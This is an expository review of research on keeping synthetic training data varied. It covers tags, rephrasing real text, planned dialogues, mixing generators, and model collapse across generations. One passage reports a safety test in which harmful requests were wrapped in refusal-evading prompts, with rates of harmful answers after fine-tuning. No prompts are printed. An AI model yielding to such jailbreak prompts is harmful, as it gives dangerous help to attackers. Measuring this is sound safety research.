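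The team pretrained models with up to 2.5 billion parameters. They measured the variety of stories by the entropy of features such as genre and location, where higher entropy means a more even spread. At the largest size, the ordinary base model scored 8.56, the ordinary fine-tuned model 6.88 and the model with tags 8.30, so the tags closed about 85% of the gap between the first two. Average accuracy on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests was almost the same with tags (62.3%) as without (62.4%), and GSM8K accuracy was 36.4% with tags and 35.4% without.

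The same Qwen3 model wrote the tags and labeled the features of the finished stories, and the features in the tags overlap with those it labeled. This may favor the method, but the method also increased variety, measured by embedding similarity, on three sets of chat prompts.

A developer can't get the full benefit of tags by adding them to an existing chat model, because using them only in fine-tuning gave much less variety than using them from pretraining onward. When the fully trained 2.5-billion-parameter model skipped the tags and answered directly, its score fell to 7.01, barely above ordinary fine-tuning. The tests stopped at supervised fine-tuning, so preference tuning could still narrow the model's answers. Other recent work, including *PRISM* (2026) and *Forty Shades of Blue*, trains models to produce different kinds of answer in a controllable way.

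In another experiment, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 synthetic stories, each restricted to 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary fine-tuning, the variety of topics in the model's own stories closely followed the variety in the data, but with tags it depended much less on the data. When they restricted the types of character instead, the narrower data made almost no difference to the model with tags.

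## Taking variety from real text, planned structure and several models

Even with better prompts, the variety still has to come from the chat model. A developer can instead use a source outside the chat model to decide what each example will contain, and have the chat model only write it. Refining a base model's drafts works this way, with the base model as the source. Real documents, planned outlines and a mixture of generators can also be the source.

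Suppose a share $s_i$ of the specifications call for kind $i$. The model follows its specification with probability $f$ and otherwise writes what it prefers, which is kind $i$ with probability $g_i$. The share of kind $i$ in the dataset is then

$$f s_i + (1-f)\,g_i.$$

The sharpened model in the earlier example wrote tide problems 0.03% of the time. If a fifth of the specifications ask for tides and the model follows 90% of them, about 18% of the dataset will be about tides. If no specification asks for tides, they can appear only in the 10% of cases where the model doesn't follow the specification, so their share is at most 0.003%. The range of the source and how faithfully the model follows it therefore limit how varied the dataset can be.

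### Rewriting real messages

For *Generative Data Refinement*, a Google DeepMind team took 100,000 pairs of messages from /pol/, a 4chan discussion board notorious for racist and obscene posts. Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrote each pair to remove the toxic content and keep the rest. For comparison, the model also wrote 100,000 short conversations without using real text as a source.

The team measured repetition with ROUGE-2, which scores how many two-word sequences two texts share. The average score across pairs was 0.0037 for the real messages, 0.0038 for the rewritten ones and 0.012 for the freely generated conversations. The free conversations also formed several dense clusters on a map of their embeddings, while the rewritten messages did not.

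These averages are tiny because most pairs of messages have nothing in common, but a serious collapse would still raise them noticeably. If the model had turned 5% of the messages into the same text, those copies alone would have added about 0.0025 to the average. The comparison with free generation is less informative because a better prompt might have made those conversations more varied.

The rewritten messages also kept useful content. After fine-tuning on them, a smaller Gemini model answered 92% of questions about facts from the original posts. Its replies also sounded more human. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to identify 31% of them as model-written, up from 4% before fine-tuning.

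### Rephrasing web pages for pretraining

Rephrasing is now common in pretraining. DatologyAI, for example, produced trillions of rephrased tokens for Trinity Large. *BeyondWeb* describes the firm's method, which rewrites web pages in several formats and styles, such as question-and-answer pairs and teaching material.

In its main test, BeyondWeb trained 8-billion-parameter models on 180 billion tokens, 40% of them synthetic. Average accuracy on 14 benchmarks was 63.7% with BeyondWeb data, 61.1% with NVIDIA's rephrased web data, 58.6% with Cosmopedia (textbooks, blog posts and stories that a model wrote from topic prompts) and 56.6% with web text alone. The advantage of single-format data leveled off during training, while BeyondWeb's kept growing.

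Datology AI attributes this to variety in style, but the datasets differ in other ways. BeyondWeb started from carefully selected pages. Cosmopedia has only about 27 billion tokens, so the models were trained on it almost three times, and that repetition alone could make Cosmopedia's benefits level off.

*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) tests style more cleanly. Its data came from a model that rewrote web pages as FAQs, maths problems, tables or tutorials. In the table version, 59% of lines belonged to tables, against about 1% in ordinary web text. At all ten proportions of synthetic data tested, models whose synthetic text was all FAQs had a higher loss on a broad collection of texts than models whose synthetic text included every format except FAQs.

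Rephrasing can preserve topics while making the form more uniform. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), 99.2% of rephrased texts stayed in the same topic cluster as their originals, but with only eight clusters, this comparison would miss finer changes in topic. The rephrased text was also somewhat less diverse than the original, as measured by how predictable it was.

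Rewriting the same page many times brings back the problem of too few seeds. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) found diminishing returns from repeated rewrites, which often covered very similar topics even when their styles differed. Giving the model a different question for each rewrite made the results more varied in wording and meaning.

### Instructions from real questions

A web page supplies a topic but may not suggest the many things a user could ask about it. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) also took questions from people. They made about 18 million templates from search queries, forum posts and chatbot requests by replacing specific details with labeled blanks, as in "Compare and contrast [entity A] and [entity B]."

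For each web document, a search program finds six templates that can be filled in and answered using the document. A small model fills in the blanks and writes the answer, at least 80% of which must come directly from the document. Another model then removes poor results.

On one large web collection, this produced about 1.08 billion instructions from 4.3 million templates. No template accounted for more than 0.09% of the instructions, and most appeared fewer than 1,000 times. However, differently worded templates can describe the same task, so there are probably fewer distinct tasks than templates. About half of the instructions came from templates based on GooAQ, a collection of search questions, and another 27% came from Reddit.

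Patel and colleagues also estimated how the number of templates in use grows with the number of documents $x$:

$$\text{templates used} \approx 16{,}891\,x^{0.24}.$$

Ten times as many documents would yield only about 1.7 times as many templates. A larger collection adds many new facts but relatively few new kinds of request.

FineInstructions compared 1.8-billion-parameter models, each pretrained on 300 billion tokens of one kind of data. The model trained on FineInstructions data scored 33.0% on MixEval, a mixture of knowledge and reasoning questions, compared with 27.1% for the model trained on an earlier set of synthetic questions and answers and 24.0% for the model trained on ordinary web text. These results show that the whole method works, but not how much the variety of templates contributed. Training entirely on questions and answers also prepares a model well for a test made of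 questions.

### Planning a conversation before writing it

When no document contains the kind of example a developer needs, the developer can plan the structure of each example and have a chat model write the text.

The plan can come from a hand-written list of options. In *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity* (2026), people define the possible roles, personas and topics, one model picks a combination, and another writes the dialogue. A model that picks combinations may still pick typical ones too often, a bias that a random draw would avoid. In *AnchorSIPS* (2026), a set of synthetic interviews about symptoms of psychosis risk, the plan fixes the case, the diagnosis and all the interviewer's questions, and the model writes only the patient's words. Automatic checks then compare the text with the plan.

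In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson (2026) instead learned to generate plans from real conversations. Each plan is a sequence of moves, such as a tutor's hint followed by a student's attempt. They used 2,500 maths tutoring sessions and 1,040 emotional-support conversations, all with labeled moves. A plan gets a high reward if it resembles real conversations in features such as how often each move occurs and how long the student stays confused.

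Reinforcement learning that only maximizes this reward would keep producing the best-scoring plan. Asthana and colleagues used a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each plan $x$ with probability proportional to its reward $R(x)$. If there were only three possible plans, with rewards of 5, 3 and 2, it would produce them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

The network adds one move at a time. If $P(a_t \mid s_{t-1})$ is the probability of adding move $a_t$ to the unfinished plan $s_{t-1}$, training minimizes

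$$\Big(\ln Z + \sum_t \ln P(a_t \mid s_{t-1}) - \ln R(x)\Big)^2,$$

where $Z$ is a constant that the network also learns. If this is zero for every plan, the probabilities of a plan's moves multiply to $R(x)/Z$, as intended.

The preference-tuning objective has the same optimum as a GFlowNet if the reward is $\ln R(x)$, $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model gives every plan equal probability. So a GFlowNet isn't the only way to sample plans in proportion to $R(x)$. The reinforcement-learning method in the comparison below used the same reward, but its description includes no penalty for concentrating on a few plans.

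Each method produced 1,500 conversations per subject. Fidelity here measures how well individual conversations fit among the real ones, and coverage measures how much of the range of real conversations they reach. Both have a maximum of 1. These are the results when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the text:

| Method | Tutoring fidelity | Tutoring coverage | Support fidelity | Support coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
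| Chat model alone | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Reinforcement-learning plans | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| GFlowNet plans | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Other real conversations | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The GFlowNet was clearly best for tutoring. For emotional support, it raised coverage only slightly above that of the chat model alone and lowered fidelity considerably. When GPT-5.6-terra wrote the support conversations instead, the GFlowNet version had a coverage of 0.22, and 41% of its conversations were unlike any real ones.

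Even the tutoring conversations were still easy to recognize as synthetic. They scored about 71 on a scale where 0 means a classifier can't tell generated conversations from real ones and 100 means it separates them perfectly. Real conversations scored 9 on the same test.

The scores may also be too favorable, because the features that describe moves come from the plan rather than the finished text. If the plan calls for a student to make a mistake but the chat model writes a correct answer, the conversation still counts as containing a mistake. Asthana and colleagues did not test how often this happens.

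Training classifiers on the tutoring data and testing them on real sessions gives a more practical measure. On predicting whether the student's confusion was resolved, the F1 score was 0.64 with GFlowNet plans, 0.57 with the chat model alone and 0.79 with real training data. On detecting whether a session went off topic, none of the synthetic datasets written by Gemini did better than always guessing the more common answer, while training on real data scored 0.89.

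### Mixing the output of several models

Another way to add variety is to use several generators, which requires neither real documents nor a plan. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt compared this approach with using a single generator. They started with about 13,500 questions that people had written and answered, then replaced the human answers to make two versions of the dataset. In one, a Llama 3.1 chat model answered all the questions. In the other, Llama and three models from other developers each answered a quarter of them. The students were the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama chat models.

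All the generators used a more limited vocabulary than people. Schaffelder and Gatt described the number of different words in a text of $n$ tokens with Heaps' law, $V(n) = Kn^b$. For human answers, $K$ was 12.5 and $b$ was 0.618, while for GPT-4o they were 21.0 and 0.557. At 10,000 tokens, the curves give about 3,700 different words for people and 3,500 for GPT-4o, but at a million tokens they give about 64,000 and 46,000. The difference can therefore look small in a short sample. Schaffelder and Gatt fitted a separate curve for each model, so these results don't show how much combining text from several models increases vocabulary.

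They then measured how well each student predicted human-written answers that it hadn't seen. The table shows perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower numbers are better. The generators were about the same size as the student.

| Fine-tuning data | 8B student | 70B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.33 | 5.94 |
| Llama's answers | 11.04 | 5.86 |
| Four models' answers | 6.88 | 4.42 |
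| Human answers | 4.34 | 3.68 |

The mixture moved both students closer to human writing, though not as close as human data did. In most cases, the students' answers became less predictable to the original Llama model, but how varied they were in meaning did not change significantly.

The experiment doesn't separate the number of generators from their identity. The single generator was always a Llama model, so the students in that condition learned from their own model family. Training on answers from GPT-4o alone might also have brought their output closer to human writing.

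Mixing generators had less consistent effects on safety. Fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. Schaffelder and Gatt tested this by placing harmful requests inside prompts designed to get around refusals. The table shows how often the 70-billion-parameter student gave a seriously harmful answer, according to a Llama judge.

| Size of the generators | Llama only | Four models |
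|---|---|---|
| Small | 64.1% | 39.6% |
| Medium | 21.9% | 28.8% |
| Large | 30.1% | 50.8% |

The rate was 14.1% before fine-tuning and 48.4% after training on human answers. Mixing helped with small generators but hurt with larger ones. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models may refuse in different ways and so give the student conflicting examples, but they didn't test this. Students trained on human data wrote lower-quality answers, so their harmful answers may have been less useful to an attacker.

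The evidence of a benefit is stronger for reasoning tasks. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) fine-tuned student models on a fixed number of puzzle solutions from one, six or twelve models, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. Given 64 attempts per puzzle, a 4-billion-parameter student solved about 18 percentage points more of the test puzzles when the training solutions came from twelve models than when they came from one.

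A single generator can also supply useful variety. Zhang, Wu and Li had one model write all the solutions to a set of maths problems, then built one training set from solutions with varied reasoning steps and another from solutions with very similar steps. Given eight attempts per problem, student models trained on the varied set scored 3.4 to 6.2 points higher on average across ten maths benchmarks than those trained on the similar set. The number of generators is therefore only a rough guide to how varied the reasoning is.

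### Why five models may be worth fewer than two

Different chat models often give similar answers to the same request, as Jiang and colleagues found, so adding another model may add little. Statisticians describe a related problem with an effective sample size. If $n$ measurements are equally variable and each pair has a correlation of $\rho$, their average is as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

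independent measurements. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to classify software. Their answers had a correlation of about 0.52, which made them worth about 1.6 independent models. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth fewer than two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for models that grade text.

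Those figures are for classification, so they can't be applied directly to generated datasets. The benefit for a dataset depends mainly on whether the models neglect the same things. Suppose five models each write 20 maths problems. If all five write about tides 0.03% of the time, the chance of getting at least one tide problem is 3%, the same as with 100 problems from one such model. If one of the five instead writes about tides 5% of the time, the chance rises to about 65%.

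A developer should choose generators that differ, and using models from different developers is a reasonable start. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to make the same mistakes if they came from the same developer or had the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, so a set of the most accurate models may be less varied than it looks.

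*Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) describes an experiment in which models repeatedly wrote ranked lists. The lists often began with the same familiar ideas, but further questioning revealed less common ideas characteristic of each model. A developer who takes only one answer per request would mostly collect the ideas the models share.

### Cost, real data and privacy

Rewriting needs a large supply of real text and a model call for every item. *Generative Data Refinement* estimates that rewriting takes at most about a third of the computation needed to train a model on the same data, because processing a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes about six.

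Using small models can considerably reduce the computation needed. In Datology AI's tests, a 3-billion-parameter rephraser gave an average benchmark accuracy of 48.8%, against 49.2% for one with 8 billion. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from going beyond 1 billion parameters, although one complicated prompt worked better with 4 billion. Patel and colleagues also saved computation by having their model mark the start and end of a passage, which a program then copied from the document.

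A planner can be much smaller than a language model, but it takes more human work. The GFlowNet method needed real conversations with labeled moves, and experts had to choose the features that defined a good plan. A hand-written list of options needs no real data, but it covers only what its writers think of. Mixing generators is the easiest method to set up, and its cost depends mainly on model prices.

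Rewriting can make private text usable for training. In a test on more than 20,000 sentences, Gemini 1.5 Pro removed 99% of the personal information, while a commercial detection service found 53% of it. The Google DeepMind team also trained models on invented company records in which some facts were private. The model trained on the original records answered 32% of questions about public facts and 26% of questions about private ones. The model trained on rewritten records answered 25% of the public questions and none of the private ones.

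Rewriting does not formally guarantee privacy, because the rewriter can miss details, and facts spread over several documents may still identify someone. The GFlowNet method doesn't guarantee it either. Asthana and colleagues checked for copying by comparing features such as message length and the frequency of moves, but this would not reveal a copied name.

Taking variety from real text also raises copyright concerns. *Generative Data Refinement* leaves copyrighted material to future work, and the answers in FineInstructions are mostly direct excerpts, so a developer may need permission to use the source documents. Using several models to generate the data doesn't require new source documents, but the developer has to comply with each model's license or terms of use.

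## Narrow data over successive generations of models

A developer can use a student model to write the training data for the next student, and repeat this for several generations. Rare kinds of example can disappear along the way. A dataset may omit them by chance because it is finite, or a model may produce common kinds more often than they appeared in its training data, leaving fewer of the rare ones.

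### Chance and sharpening

Suppose that each student reproduces the proportions in its training data exactly, then writes $N$ examples for the next student. As before, a kind of example with probability $p$ is missing from the new dataset with probability $(1-p)^N$. With 1,000 examples, a kind that makes up 0.1% of the data has about a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation. If it survives, its share may be higher or lower than before, and it runs a similar risk in the next generation. The chance that it disappears within five generations is about 73% with 1,000 examples per generation, but only about 4% with 10,000.

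This happens even though the generator is unbiased. Over many separate chains, the average share of the rare kind stays at 0.1%, because the chains in which it becomes more common balance those in which it dies out. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that this average is the wrong measure, since developers train one chain of large models, not hundreds. Real student models can keep rare kinds better than in this calculation, because they may still write a kind they learned in pretraining even if the latest dataset lacks it.

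Sharpening reduces the share of rare kinds even when the number of examples is unlimited. Suppose that 10% of the original problems are of a minority kind, and that each model raises the proportions in its training data to the power 1.5 and rescales them. The odds against the minority start at 9 to 1. After the first model they are $9^{1.5} = 27$ to 1, which gives the minority a share of 3.6%. After the second they are $27^{1.5} \approx 140$ to 1, a share of 0.7%, and after the third about 1,660 to 1, a share of 0.06%. After $k$ generations the odds are $9^{1.5^k}$ to 1, so each generation removes a larger fraction of the minority's remaining share than the one before.

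Keeping some original data in every training set changes the outcome. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the mixture for generation $t$ as

$$D_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,D_0 + \lambda_t\,p_{\theta_t},$$

where $D_0$ is the human data, $p_{\theta_t}$ is the current model's output and $\lambda_t$ is the synthetic share. If $\lambda_t$ is always one half, the second model's training set is half original data with 10% minority problems and half synthetic data with 3.6%, which gives 6.8%. The table continues the calculation.

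| Model | Minority share it writes, synthetic data only | Minority share in its training set, half original | Minority share it writes, half original |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6% | 10% | 3.6% |
| Second | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| Third | 0.06% | 6.0% | 1.6% |
| Eventually | 0% | 5.7% | 1.5% |

The share in the training set settles where one more generation leaves it unchanged, which is the solution of

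$$x = 0.05 + 0.5\,\frac{x^{1.5}}{x^{1.5}+(1-x)^{1.5}}.$$

The original data stops the decline, but the minority's share of the training set is still only 5.7%, a little over half of what it was. The model itself writes minority problems only 1.5% of the time, which a developer who looked only at the training set would miss.

### Why the sharpening may not repeat

Assuming a constant power of 1.5 is probably too pessimistic for most real chains. Supervised fine-tuning alone has a power of about 1, because it trains the student to match its data, but sampling the student at a low temperature sharpens its output again.

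For preference tuning, the effect depends on the reference model. If raters favor typical text, tuning raises the reference model's probabilities to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$. Suppose that this power is 1.5 in the first generation:

- If every generation starts from the same reference model, it ends at the same optimum, and the minority share stays at 3.6%.
- If each generation starts from the previous tuned model, while the raters' idea of typical text stays the same, the powers relative to the original model are 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The minority share falls to 3.6%, 1.2% and 0.4%.
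- The share reaches 0.06% in the third generation only if the raters come to favor whatever is typical of the latest model.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found that the model each round of training starts from matters in practice too. They gave a model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, and then repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' output. When supervised fine-tuning restarted from the same initial model each time, the trait usually stayed level or faded. In tests with free-form documents instead of chat answers, it grew in only 12 of 270 trials. With DPO, traits often kept growing if each round continued from the previous weights, but mostly did not if each round restarted.

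The DPO result is partly due to the training setup, because Roe and colleagues marked the newest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected. Traits also measure coverage only indirectly, since a model could keep the same optimistic tone for twenty generations while writing about fewer and fewer topics.

### Early experiments

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, were among the first to measure the loss of variety over generations. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small base model from Meta, on human-written news summaries, scientific abstracts or stories. They then used the fine-tuned model to rewrite the whole training set, fine-tuned a fresh copy of OPT-350M on the result, and repeated the process until they had six models. The table shows, as percentages, distinct-3 (the share of three-word sequences that are unique) and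 a score for variety in meaning based on the average distance between embeddings.

| Task | Distinct-3: people | First model | Sixth model | Meaning: people | First model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| Stories | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

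Wording became steadily more repetitive, while variety in meaning hardly changed except for a small drop in the abstracts. Guo and colleagues conclude that diversity fell fastest for stories, the most creative task, but this is true only of sentence structure, not of distinct-3. Most of the stories' loss in distinct-3 came with the first model, which was trained only on human stories. From the first model to the sixth, distinct-3 fell more than three times as much for summaries and abstracts as for stories.

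The sampling settings may explain this. Guo and colleagues sampled summaries at a temperature of 0.3 with a nucleus threshold of 0.1. For stories, the values were 0.7 and 0.9. The summary settings strongly favor the most likely tokens in every generation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of recursive training from that of such narrow sampling.

They also tried adding a fresh tenth of the human stories to each generation's synthetic data, or about one human story for every four synthetic ones. This barely slowed the decline. With a similar mixture in the sharpening example, the minority's share of the training set would fall from 10% to about 2.3%, so a modest amount of human text may not be enough.

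Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known experiments on recursive training in 2023 and then in *Nature* in 2024. They attribute model collapse to three kinds of error, which *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) summarizes: the dataset is finite, the model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best model available. The calculation with $(1-p)^N$ accounts only for the finite dataset.

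In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) re-examine the results of a test that fine-tuned OPT-125M on Wikipedia text, then trained later models on their predecessors' output. Perplexity on real text rose at first, then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level. Later models produced more of the text to which the original model assigned high probability, as expected from sharpening. They also produced some text that the original model would almost never have generated, so the chain accumulated new errors as well as losing variety.

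### Replacing data and accumulating it

In the main versions of these experiments, each new dataset replaced the old one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers keep the old data in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They pretrained small language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new dataset of the same size, and the next model trained either on that dataset alone or on all the data so far.

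When new synthetic data replaced the older data, the loss on held-out stories rose from one generation to the next, and it rose faster when the synthetic data was sampled at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. When new data was added to the older data instead, the loss stayed level or fell. This advantage could come partly from having more data, so another test used synthetic datasets that grew to the same size but included no older data. The models still got worse, though more slowly than when the dataset stayed the same size.

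They explain the difference with a chain of linear regression models, in which each model adds some random error to the data it generates. If the first model's error counts as 1, the total after $n$ generations is:

- with replacement, $1+1+\dots+1 = n$;
- with a growing dataset that comes entirely from the latest model, roughly $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$, which keeps rising slowly;
- with accumulation, at most $1+\tfrac14+\dots+\tfrac1{n^2}$, which never exceeds $\pi^2/6 \approx 1.64$.

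After ten generations these come to 10, about 2.9 and at most 1.55. With accumulation, each new model's mistakes make up a smaller share of the data, so they affect the next model less. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse in well-behaved models, but it also constructs others that collapse even with accumulation.

Rare features can also disappear while the average error stays bounded. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with photographs of faces, image models trained on accumulating data still generated both men and women but seemed to stop generating glasses and accessories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories used as "real" data in the language experiment, so that data was already synthetic and fairly uniform.

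Accumulation is less effective against sharpening than against random error. In the example with a 10% minority and a power of 1.5, if each model adds a batch of problems the same size as the original dataset, the tenth model trains on data with 2.0% minority problems and writes them 0.3% of the time. These shares are far higher than under replacement, but they keep falling because the original data makes up less and less of the total. Holding the original data at half of every training set would have kept the minority share of the training data at 5.7%.

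### The dispute over small amounts of synthetic data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. They studied linear regression on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. As the amount of data grows, the ordinary sources of error shrink toward zero, but a further term remains:

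$$\zeta \approx p_2^2\,\operatorname{tr}\Delta.$$

Here $p_2$ is the synthetic share of the data, and $\operatorname{tr}\Delta$ measures how much the relationship in the synthetic data differs from the real one. More data doesn't reduce this term, so the error can't fall below it.

That floor is proportional to the square of the synthetic share, so at 50% synthetic data it is a quarter of its height at 100%, and at 1% it is one ten-thousandth. "Collapse" in this sense can mean that an excellent model stops improving, rather than that successive models degrade until they produce gibberish.

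The result also concerns plausible problems with systematically wrong solutions, rather than correct solutions to too few kinds of problem. In the main analysis, the real and synthetic examples have the same distribution of inputs and differ only in their answers. The analysis covers only one round of training.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that researchers use "model collapse" for too many things. In 28 papers they found eight definitions, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, variance shrinking to zero, and the loss of rare real examples. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled over five generations and then leveled off. This was counted as collapse in one paper, which used the term for any increase, but not by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who required unlimited growth. Mathematical results can also mislead. When each normal distribution in a chain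 is fitted to samples from the one before, the distance from the original grows without limit because the mean drifts, not because the tails are lost, although both happen at the same time.

They argue that researchers should study the conditions of real pretraining, where datasets grow, filtering improves, and new synthetic text joins the older data instead of replacing it. Under these conditions they expect models to lose some rare kinds of text, but they don't expect a catastrophic rise in error. Rylan Schaeffer was also an author of the accumulation study, so the two papers aren't independent.

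Their estimate of the time to total collapse is reassuring, but it does not cover earlier losses of diversity. If each generation draws $D$ examples from the last without bias, the expected number of generations until only one kind is left is proportional to $D$ times the entropy of the original distribution. For web-scale pretraining, this would take trillions of generations. But rare kinds disappear long before then, and the estimate leaves out sharpening. $D$ may also be only 1,000 for a fine-tuning set, and its developer may well discard the previous set when a new one is ready.

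### Chat models that write their own instructions

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies the case closest to current practice. In each generation, a chat model writes new problems, a stronger model (GPT-5-mini) checks the answers, and the developer adds the results to the real data and all earlier synthetic data. The developer then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original chat model on the whole collection.

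The study measured separate skills as well as overall accuracy. A language model listed the skills each GSM8K problem requires. A statistical method from educational testing then estimated which skills the chat model had mastered, assuming it had a 90% chance of answering correctly if it had every skill a problem requires and a 10% chance otherwise. After training on the accumulated synthetic data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got better at skills where it was already strong, such as handling money, and worse at skills where it was weak, such as algebra and scheduling. Other datasets showed a similar pattern.

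Luo and colleagues call this a polarization of competence. They say it happens because a model left to itself writes too many problems of the kinds it already handles well. Measurement noise would tend to do the opposite, since unusually low scores usually rise on a second measurement. Still, no expert checked the skill labels, and Luo and colleagues treat the scores as a rough guide.

Their remedy, called KITE, works as follows in each generation:

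1. Estimate the model's weak skills and ask it for new problems that need them.
2. While it writes, multiply the probability of each possible token by its rank raised to the power 0.75, so that the most likely token gains nothing and lower-ranked ones gain more.
3. For each of 2,000 candidate problems, sample ten answers and measure how much they differ in meaning, with more weight on answers the model considers likely.
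4. Keep 500 problems from the middle of the range, between the 20th and 80th percentiles of disagreement.
5. Have GPT-5-mini supply checked answers.

The score in the third step is $-\ln \operatorname{tr}(A^2)$, where $A$ is a weighted matrix of similarities between the answers, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1. The exponential of this score is an effective number of different answers, closely related to the Vendi score. If all ten answers agree, the problem is probably too easy, or the model is confidently wrong. If the answers are all different, the problem may be too hard to learn from.

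The change to the token probabilities is risky. In the earlier example, where the model chooses a profession and has a 1% chance of writing nonsense, the change would raise that chance to 82%. Real models must have thinner tails than the invented one, or the later steps must remove many bad problems.

After five generations, KITE had the highest average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks for all five chat models tested. These are the averages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

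| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 43.5% |
| Human data only | 44.6% |
| Human data and problems from *Self-Instruct* prompting | 43.9% |
| Human data and KITE problems | 45.2% |
| KITE without targeting weak skills | 43.2% |
| KITE without the change to token probabilities | 44.9% |

KITE beat human data alone by 0.7 to 1.0 points across the five models. Adding ordinary synthetic problems to the human data gave worse results than using the human data alone. On one model, most of KITE's gain depended on choosing the right skills, while the more varied sampling added only about 0.3 points. In a longer test, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct kept improving on every benchmark for nine generations, by smaller and smaller amounts.

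Luo and colleagues also tested text without skill labels, using Wikipedia articles and leaving out the first step. At temperatures of both 0.3 and 1.0, the model's text mostly had low perplexity, so it had few of the surprising passages found in human writing. The perplexity of KITE's text varied more. Over five generations, perplexity on real articles rose steadily for models trained on the high-temperature text and stayed about level for models trained on KITE's text. A model usually assigns higher probability to its own text than to human text, so low perplexity alone doesn't show which topics are missing.

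These results don't show that a chat model can keep improving entirely by itself. The answers come from a stronger model, and the human data stays in the training set throughout, which limits how far accuracy can fall. Luo and colleagues also didn't remeasure the separate skills after using KITE, so it is unknown whether the weak ones recovered.

### Recursive answers to medical questions

In *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (September 2026), Bhandari and Lingthep tested replacement in a specialized subject. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters on 5,000 biomedical question-answer pairs. They then trained three further generations, each on its predecessor's answers to the same questions. They also trained a control chain on the original answers in every generation, to separate the effect of synthetic data from that of repeated fine-tuning.

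The table shows the change from the first generation to the fourth on 1,000 expert-labeled questions, averaged over two runs. Disease F1 compares the diseases named in the model's answer with those named in the reference answer. The support rate is the share of medical terms in the model's answer that also appear in the passage supplied with the question.

| Change in | 0.5B, synthetic | 0.5B, original | 3B, synthetic | 3B, original |
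|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease F1 | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.13 | +0.01 |
| Support rate | −0.16 | +0.05 | −0.24 | +0.09 |
| Similarity to reference answer | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| Answer length in words | +5.8 | +4.2 | +18.2 | −4.6 |

The answers got longer and less faithful to the source passage. They did not become more repetitive, but Bhandari and Lingthep had blocked the models from repeating any three-token sequence within an answer, so measured repetition could hardly have increased. The larger model changed more, but two sizes and two runs are too few to establish a trend.

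The damage was probably worse because the models generated answers by greedy decoding, the most extreme form of sharpening, and because each generation started from the previous one's fine-tuned weights. On the other hand, the questions never changed, so the range of topics could not shrink. The experiment is good evidence that errors in answers accumulate under replacement, but it can't show how quickly a chat model that also writes the questions would lose rare questions.

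### Base-model drafts in a loop

Drafting data with a base model and refining it with a chat model, as in BARE, might slow the loss of variety. A literature search found no experiment comparing base-drafted and chat-written data over several generations of models.

In theory, if one fixed base model writes the drafts for every generation, a narrow student can't affect the next set of drafts. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) proves a related result for networks of models that learn from one another. A model trained only on synthetic data need not collapse if that data comes from a stable source.

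The refiner can still make rare kinds of problem rarer. Suppose again that 1% of the drafts are tide problems and the refiner turns 30% of those into shopping problems. If the same base model writes the drafts each time, every dataset contains 0.7% tide problems. If each student instead writes the next drafts, and reproduces its training data exactly, the share falls to 0.7%, 0.49% and 0.34% over three generations. Sharpening with a power of 1.5 would cut it to about one in five million over the same period. So a closed loop may lose rare kinds much more slowly if its models imitate their data without sharpening it.

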